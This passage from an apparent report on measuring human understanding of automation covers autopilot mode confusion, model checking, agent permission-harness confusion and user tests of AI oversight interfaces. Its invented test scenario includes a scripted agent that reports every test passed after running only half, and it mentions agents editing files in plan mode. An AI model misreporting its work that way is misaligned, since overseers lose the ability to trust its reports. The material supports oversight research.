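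Tmax is another problem because it depends on the slowest participant. If one participant in an online survey stops to answer the door, everyone else's score goes up. In the table, this breaks the tie between the first two participants and moves the third from the bottom to the top, though none of them did anything differently. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers fix the maximum in advance.

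The same reviewer asked whether it would be better to analyse correctness and speed separately, since newcomers mainly need to get the answer right, while experienced users mostly do already and benefit from answering faster. Another reason to separate them is that the formula hides confident error. The last two participants in the table both score 0, although one clicked "No", knowing they were lost, and the other clicked "Yes" and was certain of a wrong answer. Reporting the share of people who clicked "No", and then the share of correct answers among those who clicked "Yes", would measure confident error directly.

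The time deduction also widens the gap between self-ratings and scores. In all six groups, people rated the displays higher than they scored, but the averages don't show how much of that gap is overconfidence and how much comes from the deduction. For example, someone who answers everything correctly in half the maximum time scores 0.5. If they rate the display 0.75, their rating is 0.25 above their score even though they made no mistakes.

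The correlation of 0.25 has the same weakness. It could be low because people misjudge what they know, or because their ratings barely reflect how long they took to answer. Correlating the ratings with only the share of correct answers would be more informative. Liu and colleagues put their data online, so anyone could do this.

Participants had seen the five questions after the first picture, so they could look for the answers in the next nine. The reviewer asked for an analysis that removed this effect. The pictures were also static, so the test cannot measure whether people would notice a change of mode.

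### Three displays in a driving simulator

Two later experiments used a driving simulator. *Transparency Assessment of Automated Vehicle Human-Machine Interface* (Liu, 2024), a dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, includes both. This time the researchers used what they had learned from the survey about confusing icons to build displays that were meant to differ.

The displays also responded differently when a driver asked for steering help that the car could not provide. Two went silently into standby, leaving the driver to steer. The third warned the driver to keep steering. Drivers who had used such cars had complained about standby, and some said they switched the assistance off because they couldn't tell whether it was on.

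| Name of display | Icons | When the car cannot steer | Rated clarity (out of 100) | Rated workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Small and faint, some redundant | Waits silently | 55.5 | 35.4 |
| Trans-fog | Large, with strong contrast | Waits silently | 74.9 | 37.1 |
| Trans | Large, with strong contrast | Warns the driver | 79.8 | 28.9 |

These ratings come from the first experiment, which had 12 participants. Each made 12 short drives and filled in a questionnaire a few seconds after pressing the button for steering help.

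Trans-fog (middle row) looked good but did not tell drivers that they were still steering, yet they rated it almost as clear as Trans, which did. The difference of about five points was not statistically significant, nor was the difference in the second experiment, which had 24 participants. Better icons raised the clarity rating by nearly 20 points, while the warning barely changed it, even though the warning matters far more to a driver who thinks the car is steering. Workload ratings distinguished the two displays better in the first experiment, where people found Trans-fog significantly more demanding than Trans, but the second experiment did not confirm this.

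Liu reports that cars strayed far from the middle of the lane when drivers believed the steering was active but it was on standby. Plots of the steering angle show drivers correcting late and sharply with Fog, and earlier with Trans. These visible effects of mode confusion are more persuasive than anything in the questionnaires.

But neither experiment used the formula. The researchers wanted to replace the time to click, which gives only one number per picture and is little use in a moving car. In the first experiment they measured brain activity and found no significant differences between the displays. In the second, heart rhythm and skin conductance both indicated less effort with Trans than with Fog, but only heart rhythm also differed between Trans and Trans-fog.

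Such sensors may eventually measure effort, but they cannot measure the other half of the score. A driver who wrongly believes that the car is steering has reason to relax. Low effort is then a symptom of the confusion, and a formula that rewards it would improve the score when it should worsen it. The survey's list of questions already included whether the car was steering. If the researchers had asked this when they stopped each drive, they would have known how many people each display had misled.

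Liu suggests that regulators might one day work out how scores relate to dangerous manoeuvres, set a minimum score, and keep displays that score below it off public roads. A minimum score would be better than a threshold for ratings, which TNO could not find. But setting one would require a fixed Tmax and evidence from drives in which researchers measured both the score and the driving.

### Showing more in a nuclear control room

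Understanding matters because of what people do with it, so some researchers measure performance instead of giving a quiz. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three of the most demanding experiments of this kind. They tested whether licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator perform better when the displays show more of what the automation is doing.

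The first two experiments dealt with controllers, interlocks that block unsafe actions, and other automation for individual parts of the plant. The researchers displayed the automation's activity next to the relevant component, and added more detailed displays and spoken messages. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), reports that with these changes crews responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less taxing.

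In the third experiment, automation carried out the whole procedure for starting up a cold plant, while the crew monitored it and stepped in when it was interrupted. The extra displays showed operators which step the automation was on, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. Without them, operators had to infer what the automation was doing from the state of the plant.

Transparency did not help crews achieve more of their goals or get a better overview of the process, and they rated their own performance no higher. They also detected fewer deviations and checked the plant less often. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that designers should be cautious about extending the transparency principle to automation that acts as an agent.

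The agent's displays may have drawn attention away from the plant, or made checking it seem unnecessary, since a list of completed steps is easier to read than a large set of pressures and temperatures. But in the third experiment, the automation also did more than in the others, the crew did less, and the new information was on separate screens instead of beside the equipment. Any of these differences could explain the result. To find out, someone would have to put the agent's activity on the main plant displays and run the experiment again.

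Other research is more encouraging. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a meta-analysis in which Sargent and colleagues found that greater transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. It also made people depend more on the automation, which helps only when the automation is right. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that transparency usually helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice, though in some studies it had no effect or made them too ready to agree.

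These findings may be compatible with the nuclear ones. A person who has to accept or reject a recommendation can use the reasons for it straight away, while a person watching an agent run a plant for hours has no such moment of decision and has to work out when the display matters. Also, 12 of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used participants who were not experts in the job, so the results from licensed crews deserve more weight than their small share of the literature suggests.

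Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, are sceptical of the US Army's three-level model of what an agent should display. They found that experimenters had put the same kind of information at different levels across displays, and sometimes within a single design. When such an experiment fails to show a benefit, it is hard to know whether the model is wrong or the display did not follow it.

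They do not recommend hiding automation either. Engineers in some fields call a system transparent when users can forget it is there, as with a good video link. Skraaning and colleagues call this "seeing-through" transparency, as opposed to "seeing-into", and treat the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a case of it. The aircraft's developers had designed MCAS, an automatic function, to work unnoticed.

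How researchers measure awareness can also determine whether a display seems to work. One of the 17 experiments used both a scored test and a questionnaire on which people rated their own awareness. Transparency improved awareness on the test but had no effect on the questionnaire ratings. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. The first two nuclear experiments used the same questionnaire, and one found no change in awareness while the other found a gain. Because of that, these results are weaker evidence than the faster responses and the extra deviations the crews caught.

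## Finding mode confusion by computer analysis of an autopilot

Each participant in a questionnaire, quiz or simulator trial meets only a few of the situations a system can get into. A computer can search all of those situations if someone first writes down how the system changes mode and how its user thinks it does. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, showed how to do this with an autopilot that had surprised a crew in a simulator.

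### A climb that did not stop

The crew was one of 22 that flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators for a NASA study. Everett Palmer reported five cases from the study in which an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) retells one of them.

The crew had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when a controller cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the panel, which armed altitude capture, the function that makes the autopilot stop climbing at the chosen height. The captain also selected vertical speed mode, at about 2,000 feet a minute, and at 4,000 feet switched to a mode that holds airspeed. Three seconds later the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to start levelling off. The autopilot switched automatically to a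 levelling mode, which disarmed the capture.

A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. Earlier in the climb, this would have changed only how the aircraft climbed. Now it took the autopilot out of the levelling mode, and because the capture was no longer armed, the autopilot had no altitude to stop at. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at full rate. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and pressed the altitude hold button. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

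The captain's explanation was wrong. The capture had armed, and the captain had cancelled it by turning the wheel. A survey like the one of Dutch pilots might well have recorded this case as a malfunction, the cause those pilots named most often. The display showed the change by blanking "ALT" in one window and showing "ALT CAP" in another, but nobody can read two labels in a tenth of a second.

### Two machines on the same inputs

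Rushby modelled the autopilot as a state machine, which is a list of the states a system can be in and the rules for moving between them. He left out heights, speeds and rates of climb, and kept only the autopilot's vertical mode (vertical speed, airspeed, levelling or altitude hold) and whether the capture was armed. Six events could change these. The pilot could select vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold, or press a button to arm or disarm the capture, and the aircraft could come near the chosen altitude or reach it.

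The second, simpler state machine is the pilot's mental model. It records only whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the chosen altitude. Pressing the capture button turns that expectation on or off, and reaching the altitude turns it off. Coming near the altitude has no effect, because this pilot does not think of levelling off as a separate mode. The omission may be harmless, since a useful mental model leaves out what the pilot does not need.

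Rushby then stated when the two machines agree:

pilot expects a stop = capture is armed, or the autopilot is in levelling mode

A model checker is a program that tests such a condition in every state a system can reach. It begins at the starting state, applies each possible input, applies each input again to every state that results, and continues until it finds nothing new. There is no limit to how many sequences of inputs a pilot could produce, but the states are finite, so the search ends. If a state breaks the condition, the program prints the steps that led there. Rushby used one called Murφ, from Stanford University. On a desktop computer of the late 1990s it took 0.24 seconds to print this sequence:

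| Step | Autopilot's mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects a stop | Aircraft will stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft comes near the altitude | Levelling | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | **No** |

This is a simplified version of the captain's mistake. In the third row, the capture is no longer armed, but the pilot's expectation is still right because the autopilot is levelling off. The expectation becomes wrong after one ordinary command.

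The model also allows sequences that could never happen, such as reaching an altitude before coming near it. Rushby left them in deliberately, because if this looser model has no mismatch, a more exact one will have none either. The worst these sequences can cause is a false alarm that someone has to rule out.

A test pilot represents a real pilot much better than a single yes-or-no expectation does. But test pilots can fly only a limited number of missions, and the MD-88 surprise required a particular command during the short time the aircraft was levelling off. Rushby cites experience with computer hardware, where searching a simplified model completely has generally found more faults than testing part of the real system. He offers the method as an addition to simulator trials and thinks it could find some problems earlier and more cheaply.

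### Repairs that caused new surprises

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, and Palmer had already analysed the same case by hand. Leveson kept a list of about 15 design features that tend to mislead operators. One of them, a mode change that nobody commanded, led the pair to the autopilot's switch into levelling mode. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft was holding its new altitude.

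Rushby made that change in his model, ran the search again and found another mismatch. If the pilot armed the capture and then pressed altitude hold, the repaired autopilot disarmed the capture, but the pilot still expected the capture to work when the climb resumed. The repair had introduced this fault, which was absent from Rushby's model of the original autopilot. Leveson and Palmer had not reported it, though they had warned that their change might conflict with the designers' other goals.

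Rushby next changed the autopilot so that altitude hold suspends the capture instead of cancelling it. The third search found a case in which the pilot presses the capture button again after levelling has begun and thinks the capture is off, but the aircraft levels off anyway. For simplicity, Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button during levelling, and Murφ finally printed "No error found". This last search covered seven states: three modes with the capture armed or not, plus levelling, in which the capture is always armed.

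That last repair changed the simulated pilot as well as the autopilot. In Rushby's code, a single rule updates both when someone presses the button, so disabling the rule during levelling also removes the simulated pilot's expectation that the button will work. A real pilot might press it, assume it had worked and be surprised. The clean result therefore holds only for pilots who have learned the new rule.

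Rushby also said he had no idea whether his model matched the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot. The exercise is good evidence that the method can find such faults and that an obvious repair can create others, but it does not assess the safety of either aircraft.

### What a display must let the user tell apart

The pilot in these searches never forgets anything, so Rushby modeled forgetting by adding an input that can reverse the pilot's expectation at any moment. Murφ then found numerous mismatches. He next gave the autopilot a light that was on exactly when the capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. Mismatches could still arise between actions, but none remained immediately after an action, when the pilot most needs to predict what will happen.

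Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, whose work on autopilots Rushby cites, offer a general criterion for an adequate display. From what it shows, the user must be able to tell apart any two states that require different actions. If d(s) is what the display shows in state s and a(s) is what the user ought to do there, then

if d(s) = d(t), then a(s) = a(t)

for every pair of states s and t. The criterion does not call for showing everything. Two states that require the same action can share a display, so a designer can also use it to decide what to leave out.

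At Rushby's level of detail, the MD-88's display appears to meet this criterion, because one window showed the mode and another showed whether the capture was armed. The captain was still surprised. The criterion covers what a display shows, but not whether anyone has had time to read it. Rushby's test of the light doesn't cover this either, because the pilot in his model reads the light and acts in a single step, so the autopilot can't change in between.

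*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents, uses similar logic. It allows an agent to take an action only if the action would be safe in every state compatible with what the agent, rather than its supervisor, can currently see. It deals separately with changes that other operations make after the agent looks and before it acts, a gap like the captain's tenth of a second.

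Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, searched for mode confusion in the same way in a specification for a driver's interface. They found 23 transitions where the specification left the car's behavior unclear, all caused by three ambiguities, and 52 that broke at least one of their conditions for a clear interface. These are counts of places where a driver could be misled, and they can't be converted into a number of confused drivers. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews more work of this kind.

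### A permission setting as a state machine

The harness around an AI agent is ordinary software, so the method should work on it too. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes, for agents in general, using formal methods to verify the fixed control software around a language model, since they cannot verify the model's open-ended reasoning.

This example uses an invented harness that is simpler than any real product. In manual mode the agent asks before each edit, and in plan mode it cannot edit. When the agent asks, the user can click "don't ask again", which saves a rule allowing all edits in manual mode. The user in this example believes their most recent choice always determines how the agent handles edits.

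| Step | Label on screen | Rule saved | User expects the next edit to | The next edit will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session starts | Manual | No | Need approval | Need approval |
| User clicks "don't ask again" | Manual | Yes | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| User switches to plan mode | Plan | Yes | Be blocked | Be blocked |
| User switches back to manual | Manual | Yes | Need approval | **Go ahead** |

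The first and last rows have the same label, but the user can safely look away and wait for a question only in the first. The display therefore fails Degani and Heymann's criterion.

Deleting the saved rule whenever the mode changes would fix the problem for this user. Another user may believe that "don't ask again" lasts for the whole session, which is correct at every step in the original harness. After the repair, this second user could switch back to manual, go to lunch and return to find the agent still waiting for approval. If both users read it, a label reading "Manual, edits allowed" would meet the criterion for both.

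A real harness has more settings, but their combinations are still few for a model checker. Six permission modes, ten rules that are each on or off, and a person who is either present or absent give 6 × 2¹⁰ × 2 = 12,288 combinations. Rushby called it routine to search tens of millions of states.

Whether a person is present belongs on that list because it can change what the harness does under the same label. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 decisions that a harness has to make, each with a condition that should always hold and a way to test it. One condition is that if nobody is there to answer, as in a scheduled job, the harness should immediately refuse anything that needs approval. Another is that it should check prohibitions before it considers the permission mode. Joshi tested their own harness against 25 of the 30 conditions. Eleven held and 14 did not, including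 the one about prohibitions.

Joshi's tests run chosen scenarios instead of searching every state, and they leave out what the user believes. But one of the design options is five or six modes, each with a single name and "one plain promise". A developer could use those promises as the second machine and search for any sequence of clicks that makes the harness break a promise. This could expose exceptions such as the one Claude Code makes in plan mode when bypass mode is available, which the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) also notes. When users complain that an agent edited files in plan mode, as one did in the study by Mittal and colleagues, a model of the harness would show whether its rules permitted those edits or the software had a bug.

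The model has to match the software. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes a way to check this for the protocols that agents use to communicate. When the model checker finds a sequence that breaks a condition, the researchers replay it on the running program to see whether the fault is real.

### Goals that nobody can list

If the question is what the harness will allow, the analyst does not have to predict which tool the language model will request, just as Rushby did not predict when the aircraft would near its target altitude. The search tries every request at every point, so it covers a model that disobeys or behaves differently on each run.

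Questions about an AI agent's goals are harder to analyze this way. Rushby's model of an autopilot has four vertical modes, but there is no such list of the ways an agent might interpret "clean up the old files". A state machine could include whether an instruction is still in the text the agent receives, but not how the agent interprets it.

Computer analysis also has a theoretical limit, since *SoK* (2025) proves that no general procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will always stay within a fixed set of permissions. The proof uses a hypothetical agent told to simulate a program and delete everything if that program finishes. Anyone who could always predict the deletion could also always predict whether a program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The result doesn't rule out analysing particular agents, and a harness can still refuse the deletion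 when the agent requests it.

*Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (2025) suggests a partial workaround. It treats an agent as a finite control program plus a component that chooses at random among the permitted actions, so that a checker can work with the probabilities of different sequences of actions. But someone must first choose a few abstract states to represent everything the agent might be doing. If two goals that matter to the user end up in the same state, the analysis cannot distinguish them.

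Even the permission layer is not always fixed software. Claude Code's auto mode and some of the systems in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) let another AI model decide whether to grant permission. An analyst can include that decision as a step with two possible outcomes, and the search will then report a mismatch for any user who firmly expects one of them.

### Guessing what the user believes

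The comparison depends on the second machine, and Rushby acknowledged that nobody can observe a pilot's mental model directly. He argued that because the aim is to find designs that invite error, it is enough to test beliefs a pilot might plausibly hold, such as those the training material suggests. An autopilot that contradicts what its manual leads pilots to expect will probably mislead somebody, so the argument is convincing when the search finds a mismatch. It is much less convincing when the search finds nothing, because a real user may hold a belief that no one thought to test.

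That weakness is greater with AI agents, whose users may have based their beliefs on the wording of a button or on another company's product. Rushby suggested checking the mental model that suits one aircraft, such as the Airbus A320, against another aircraft, such as the A340, to see what pilots who move between them need to learn. A developer could do the same for people who switch between coding agents.

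The method would miss some errors even with a perfect guess at the pilot's mental model. Rushby noted that it does not cover trouble recalling the right mental model or excessive demands on attention. If the Air Inter captain knew he was in vertical speed mode and dialled 33 from his briefing, his belief about the mode was correct throughout, and a search for mismatches between his beliefs and the autopilot would have found nothing.

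Researchers do not seem to have published a comparison of this kind for an AI agent in 2025 or 2026, although they have applied model checkers to agents for other purposes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour. In the verification studies, researchers check whether an agent's plan obeys a safety rule, but translating the rule into formal language is itself difficult. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary sentences into a planning language with the right meaning only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the time. A developer who used a language model to formalise users' beliefs for a model checker's search would need to check the result by hand.

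*Anumati* (2026) uses a model checker on a seven-state procedure by which one agent accepts another's terms of use. All nine conditions held within the limits of the search. *Pramana* (2026) comes closer to Rushby's comparison because it models agents' claims, whether anyone has verified or suppressed them, and which ones the responsible person is shown. The search covered 38,563 states and found no violations, but the model has no variable for what that person concludes from the claims.

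## Testing an agent's oversight interface before release

Model checking relies on a guess about what users believe, so developers have to ask users to find out what they actually believe. Regulators of aircraft, cars and AI systems require interfaces that people can understand, but they have not set how many people may misunderstand an interface before it fails the requirement.

### What approval rules demand

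The most detailed rule, section 25.1302 of the US aviation code, covers airliner cockpits. *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, the rule's text on the government's eCFR site, requires that pilots get information "in a clear and unambiguous manner" and that equipment behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous". Pilots must also be able to intervene, and the design must help them manage their own errors, except for reckless or malicious ones and slips in hand flying. The rule dates from May 2013, two months before the crash of Asiana 214, a Boeing 777, and was still in force in August 2026. It came too late to shape the 777's design, which had been flying since the 1990s.

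| Rule | What it covers | What it asks for | In force since | Test with users | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule 25.1302 | Equipment that airliner pilots use | "Clear and unambiguous" information | 2013 | Depends on the design | None |
| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 automated lane keeping | An unambiguous instruction when the driver has to take over | January 2021 | No standard test | None |
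| UN Regulation 171 | Level 2 driver control assistance | A driver who stays engaged and knows what the system is doing | September 2024 | No standard test | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Systems that people can have "effectively overseen" | August 2024, with a later start for this article | Not required | None |

Europe's cockpit rule has nearly the same wording as the American one. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, gives guidance in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* on several problems that had already led pilots into error. A selector that can set either vertical speed or flight path angle, like the one the Air Inter captain turned, should not confuse pilots. Displays should make uncommanded mode changes noticeable and let pilots answer questions much like Wiener's about what the system is doing, what it is trying to do and what it will do next.

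A manufacturer proposes a method for showing that a cockpit complies with regulations, and the regulator agrees to it case by case. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), the manufacturer can cite the new design's similarity to an approved one, describe the design, analyse it, or try it with pilots. Trials with pilots are either evaluations or tests. An evaluation can use equipment that isn't final and usually takes place without officials, while a test requires an official to be present and equipment that matches the design submitted for approval.

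The rule therefore doesn't always require a trial. EASA expects more rigour for designs that are new, complex or closely tied to other systems, and it does not accept analysis alone for a new way of managing displays.

These trials also have no pass mark, because the FAA considers it "not feasible to establish criteria for error frequency" when nobody has a validated way to predict how often crews will make a given error. It also warns that scenarios may have been too simple if no pilot makes a mistake, and that any mistakes may be due to unrealistically hard scenarios or undertrained pilots as well as to the design. The warning is sensible, though it leaves the manufacturer and the regulator to negotiate the final judgement.

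After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, a review committee called for tests with pilots who resemble the people who will fly the aircraft. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association took this up in *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), which notes that existing guidance asks for representative pilots but has no detailed criteria for choosing them. Test pilots are trained to spot bad interfaces, so they are useful early on, but airline pilots are the closest stand-in for eventual users. A company's own engineers are comparable to test pilots when they try out its coding agent.

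Car regulators rely mainly on the manufacturer's documents and on tests of the car itself. A rule can even add to mode confusion, as the international rule on gripping the steering wheel did for the BMW driver whose accelerator had no effect.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the only one of the four written for AI. It requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand a system's limits, watch for their own over-reliance on it, and stop it. It does not require anyone to check with users that they can do these things. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for most uses. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk list.

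The US Defense Department has gone into more detail about testing methods. In May 2024 its AI office announced a set of testing frameworks, which it presented as a way to build trust in military AI (CDAO, 2024). One covers human systems integration, meaning how well people and a system work together. That December, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) made human-machine integration a required part of operational testing. Testers must assess, among other things, usability and how often the system does things it wasn't meant to do.

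But the manual as issued does not apply to generative AI, so it excludes agents built on language models. Richard and colleagues describe Agent Network, a military agent system that the department nonetheless launched in June 2026 to scan intelligence and offer commanders options, promising "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Their review does not assess whether people can supervise such systems, because that requires experiments on people, which were not among the testing practices they had collected.

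### Stopping the task to ask

The best-known way to find out what someone knows in the middle of a task is Mica Endsley's freeze-probe technique, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). An operator works in a simulator, and the researchers stop the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, hide the displays and ask about the current situation. They compare the answers with what was happening in the simulation, then let the task continue.

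The questions follow Endsley's three levels of awareness. An air traffic controller might have to say which aircraft are in the area and where, what each one intends to do, and whether any two will come too close. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) review such measures in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* and explain why testers can't infer awareness from performance alone. Awareness makes a good decision more likely but doesn't guarantee one, and an operator with poor awareness may still perform adequately. In one of Endsley's studies, people monitoring a fully automated system understood the situation less well than people who had partial automation or none.

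Self-rated awareness is much easier to collect. On SART, the most popular questionnaire, operators rate their understanding, the demands on their attention and how much attention they had available. A meta-analysis by Endsley suggests that these ratings do not predict scores on objective questions. Other research has found that they predict performance only weakly, and critics think SART mostly measures workload. Green and colleagues report that American operational tests still measure awareness mostly with questionnaires, and they advise against relying on questionnaires when awareness is critical.

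Freeze probes make a task less realistic by stopping it, and stopping a real mission could be dangerous, so researchers mostly use them in simulators. The questions also take a lot of preparation, because researchers first have to interview experts about what an operator needs to know and when.

Another objection is that hiding the display turns the test into one of memory. A pilot who would have read the altitude in half a second gets no credit for knowing where to look. In an alternative called SPAM, the task keeps running. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it at a quiet moment, and the researchers time the correct answers. This avoids the blank screen but gives busy operators a reason to put the question off. Meta-analyses have found both techniques reliable and about equally good at predicting performance, so the choice can depend on the job.

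With a coding agent, how much the memory objection matters depends on what the user is about to do. A user about to approve an edit can glance at the permission label, but one about to go to lunch will rely on memory. Researchers can cover both cases by asking once with the screen hidden and again with it visible. A user who is wrong only the first time either hadn't looked at the screen or had forgotten what it showed, while one who is wrong both times either misread it or found nothing helpful on it.

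Agents are otherwise easier to freeze than aircraft. A tester can pause the harness without the physical danger of stopping an aircraft in flight, and the harness keeps an exact record of its permission settings, the commands it has run and the text it last sent to the model. The tester can check answers against this record, except answers about the agent's goal, of which there is no record.

### An illustrative test for a coding agent

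The test below and its results are invented for illustration. Forty developers from outside the company that makes the agent each spend about 90 minutes supervising it on three jobs in a practice copy of a billing program. They can read files, open menus and do other work while they wait, as they would at their own desks.

The test uses the real harness and interface, but the agent follows a script because a live model might behave differently for each participant. This means participants can't make the agent depart far from the script. During each job, an event occurs that a supervisor ought to know about.

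| What happens | Question about it | Correct answer | Where the researchers check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the agent's plan also lets it edit files without asking | If the agent wants to change another file now, will it ask you first? | No | Permission settings |
| The harness summarises the conversation and drops "leave closed accounts alone" | Which of your instructions is the agent working from now? | All but that one | Text sent to the model |
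| The agent reports that every test passed, but it ran only half of them | Which tests has the agent run since its last edit? | The first half | Command log |

These questions cover what the agent may do, what it is doing and what it has done. The second question is about the text the agent has, not whether it will obey, because it might leave the closed accounts alone by luck.

Three of the six pauses follow the events in the table, and the other three follow stretches in which nothing went wrong. Participants answer all three questions at every pause, so the wording doesn't reveal which one matters. The uneventful pauses help identify participants who have simply become suspicious. Someone who always says that the agent won't ask, has lost an instruction and has skipped some tests would do well after the events but badly at the other three pauses.

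For each answer, participants also choose "certain", "fairly sure" or "guessing", and they can say they don't know. The researchers decide beforehand that the first two count as confident. Suppose the answers after the three events, with the screen hidden, come out like this:

| Topic | Right and confident | Right but guessing | Wrong but guessing, or don't know | Wrong and confident | Still wrong and confident with the screen visible |
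|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | 22 | 5 | 4 | **9** | 3 |
| Instructions | 3 | 4 | 8 | **25** | 25 |
| Tests run | 18 | 4 | 6 | **12** | 5 |

Testers should report the share of all answers that are both confident and wrong, which is 22.5 per cent for permission, 62.5 per cent for instructions and 30 per cent for the tests. They should not average the three, because a developer who wrongly expects a question before each edit faces a different risk from one who ships untested code. Keeping the other columns also separates doubt from confident error, which a functional transparency score does not do.

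The last column helps a designer decide what to fix. Six of the nine people who were wrong about permission corrected themselves once they could see the label, so they could read it but had not noticed it before. The other three misread it even while looking at it. None of the 25 people who were wrong about the instructions corrected themselves when they could see the screen. If the interface cannot display the summary, they were not being careless, and a brighter label or a training video would not help them.

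At the end, participants rate the interface's clarity separately for permissions, instructions and finished work. By then they have answered 18 questions about it, which may have shaken their confidence. A second group of 40 could therefore do the same jobs without the pauses for questions and give only the ratings. The company could compare the two groups' ratings to learn whether the pauses changed people's opinions, and compare the harness's logs to learn whether the pauses made people open the settings or read the command history more often.

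The ratings can't replace the questions, but they are still worth collecting. The company could use the questionnaire as a cheap early check on its next version, but only if people who were confident and wrong gave lower ratings than people who were right.

### How many people to test

Suppose the company redesigns the permission label and tests it on 40 new people, none of whom misreads it. This is encouraging, but other people might still misread it.

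If a proportion p of all users would misread the label, the chance that n randomly chosen people all get it right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 7 per cent and 40 people, that is 0.93⁴⁰, or about 0.055. A label that misleads one user in 14 would therefore still produce a clean result about once in 18 tests. The usual 95 per cent limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only one time in 20:

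p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| People tested, none of them wrong | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If everyone answers correctly, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of people tested. Lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300 people if none of them makes a mistake, or about 470 if one does. One misreading among the original 40 would raise the limit from about 7 to about 11 per cent.

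Asking each person more often does not solve this problem. Forty people questioned at six pauses give 240 answers per question, but the formula requires 240 separate people, because somebody who misunderstands the label at the first pause will probably misunderstand it at the fourth.

Small tests are good at finding common problems. If one user in five misreads a label, a test with ten people has an 89 per cent chance of including at least one who misreads it, and watching that person may be enough to show the designer what is wrong. But small tests are bad at ruling out rare problems, which still matter when a product has many users, since a problem that affects 1 per cent of 100,000 users affects 1,000 people.

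Even if all 300 participants pass a test, the result applies only to the situation they faced. They might all understand the label after approving a plan, yet be confused when an old saved rule overrides it. A harness has too many combinations of settings to test them all on 300 people. Model checking can find the sequences most likely to make a user's reasonable belief false, and the company can then test those with participants.

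A company could set a pass mark, despite the FAA's doubts about doing so for pilots. It might decide before the test to release the agent only if it can be 95 per cent sure that fewer than 5 per cent of users would be confident and wrong about deletion. That would take 59 people with no such error. The 5 per cent limit is arbitrary, and a stricter one would make sense where a mistake can't be undone. But a disappointing result is harder to argue away if the company wrote down a limit in advance.

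### What the test does to the people in it

After the first pause, participants know what the researchers are interested in, and many will start checking the permission label. By the last pause, the test may be measuring how well they have learned to pass it. The same kind of learning may have raised scores in the second round of the coding-agent experiment and in Liu's dashboard quiz.

Changing the order of the jobs spreads this effect across them but doesn't remove it. The surest way to remove it is to stop each person only once. The company would then need 120 people to get 40 first answers about each of the three events, and more for the uneventful versions. A compromise that needs a smaller group is to keep all six pauses but report the first one separately, with a warning about how few people it covers.

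Participants also know they are being watched, and those who have heard that the study is about supervising AI will supervise it more closely than usual. This would make errors rarer than in ordinary use. On the other hand, nothing real is at stake in a practice billing program, so some participants will take less care than they would with their employer's code. The two effects may not cancel out. If many people make confident errors even while alert, the company has good reason to worry, but finding few errors is less reassuring because people may be less alert in ordinary use.

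Ninety minutes is also too short to show the changes that happen over weeks, as users click through hundreds of approvals, save rules they later forget and come to expect the agent to get things right. The month-long study of Volvo drivers found large changes in behaviour that no single drive would have revealed. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching something uneventful would show up within ninety minutes, provided the events come late enough and the agent has been working smoothly until then.

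A company could do that by borrowing from SPAM during a limited release. The harness might occasionally show volunteers a single question, such as whether the agent will stop before its next edit, and compare the reply with its settings. Volunteers would be doing real work without a researcher present, and each could take part for months with only a few interruptions. But they would be more interested in the product than most users, and each question would remind them to check the label. The company would also need their permission to keep the answers.

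### Testing again after an update

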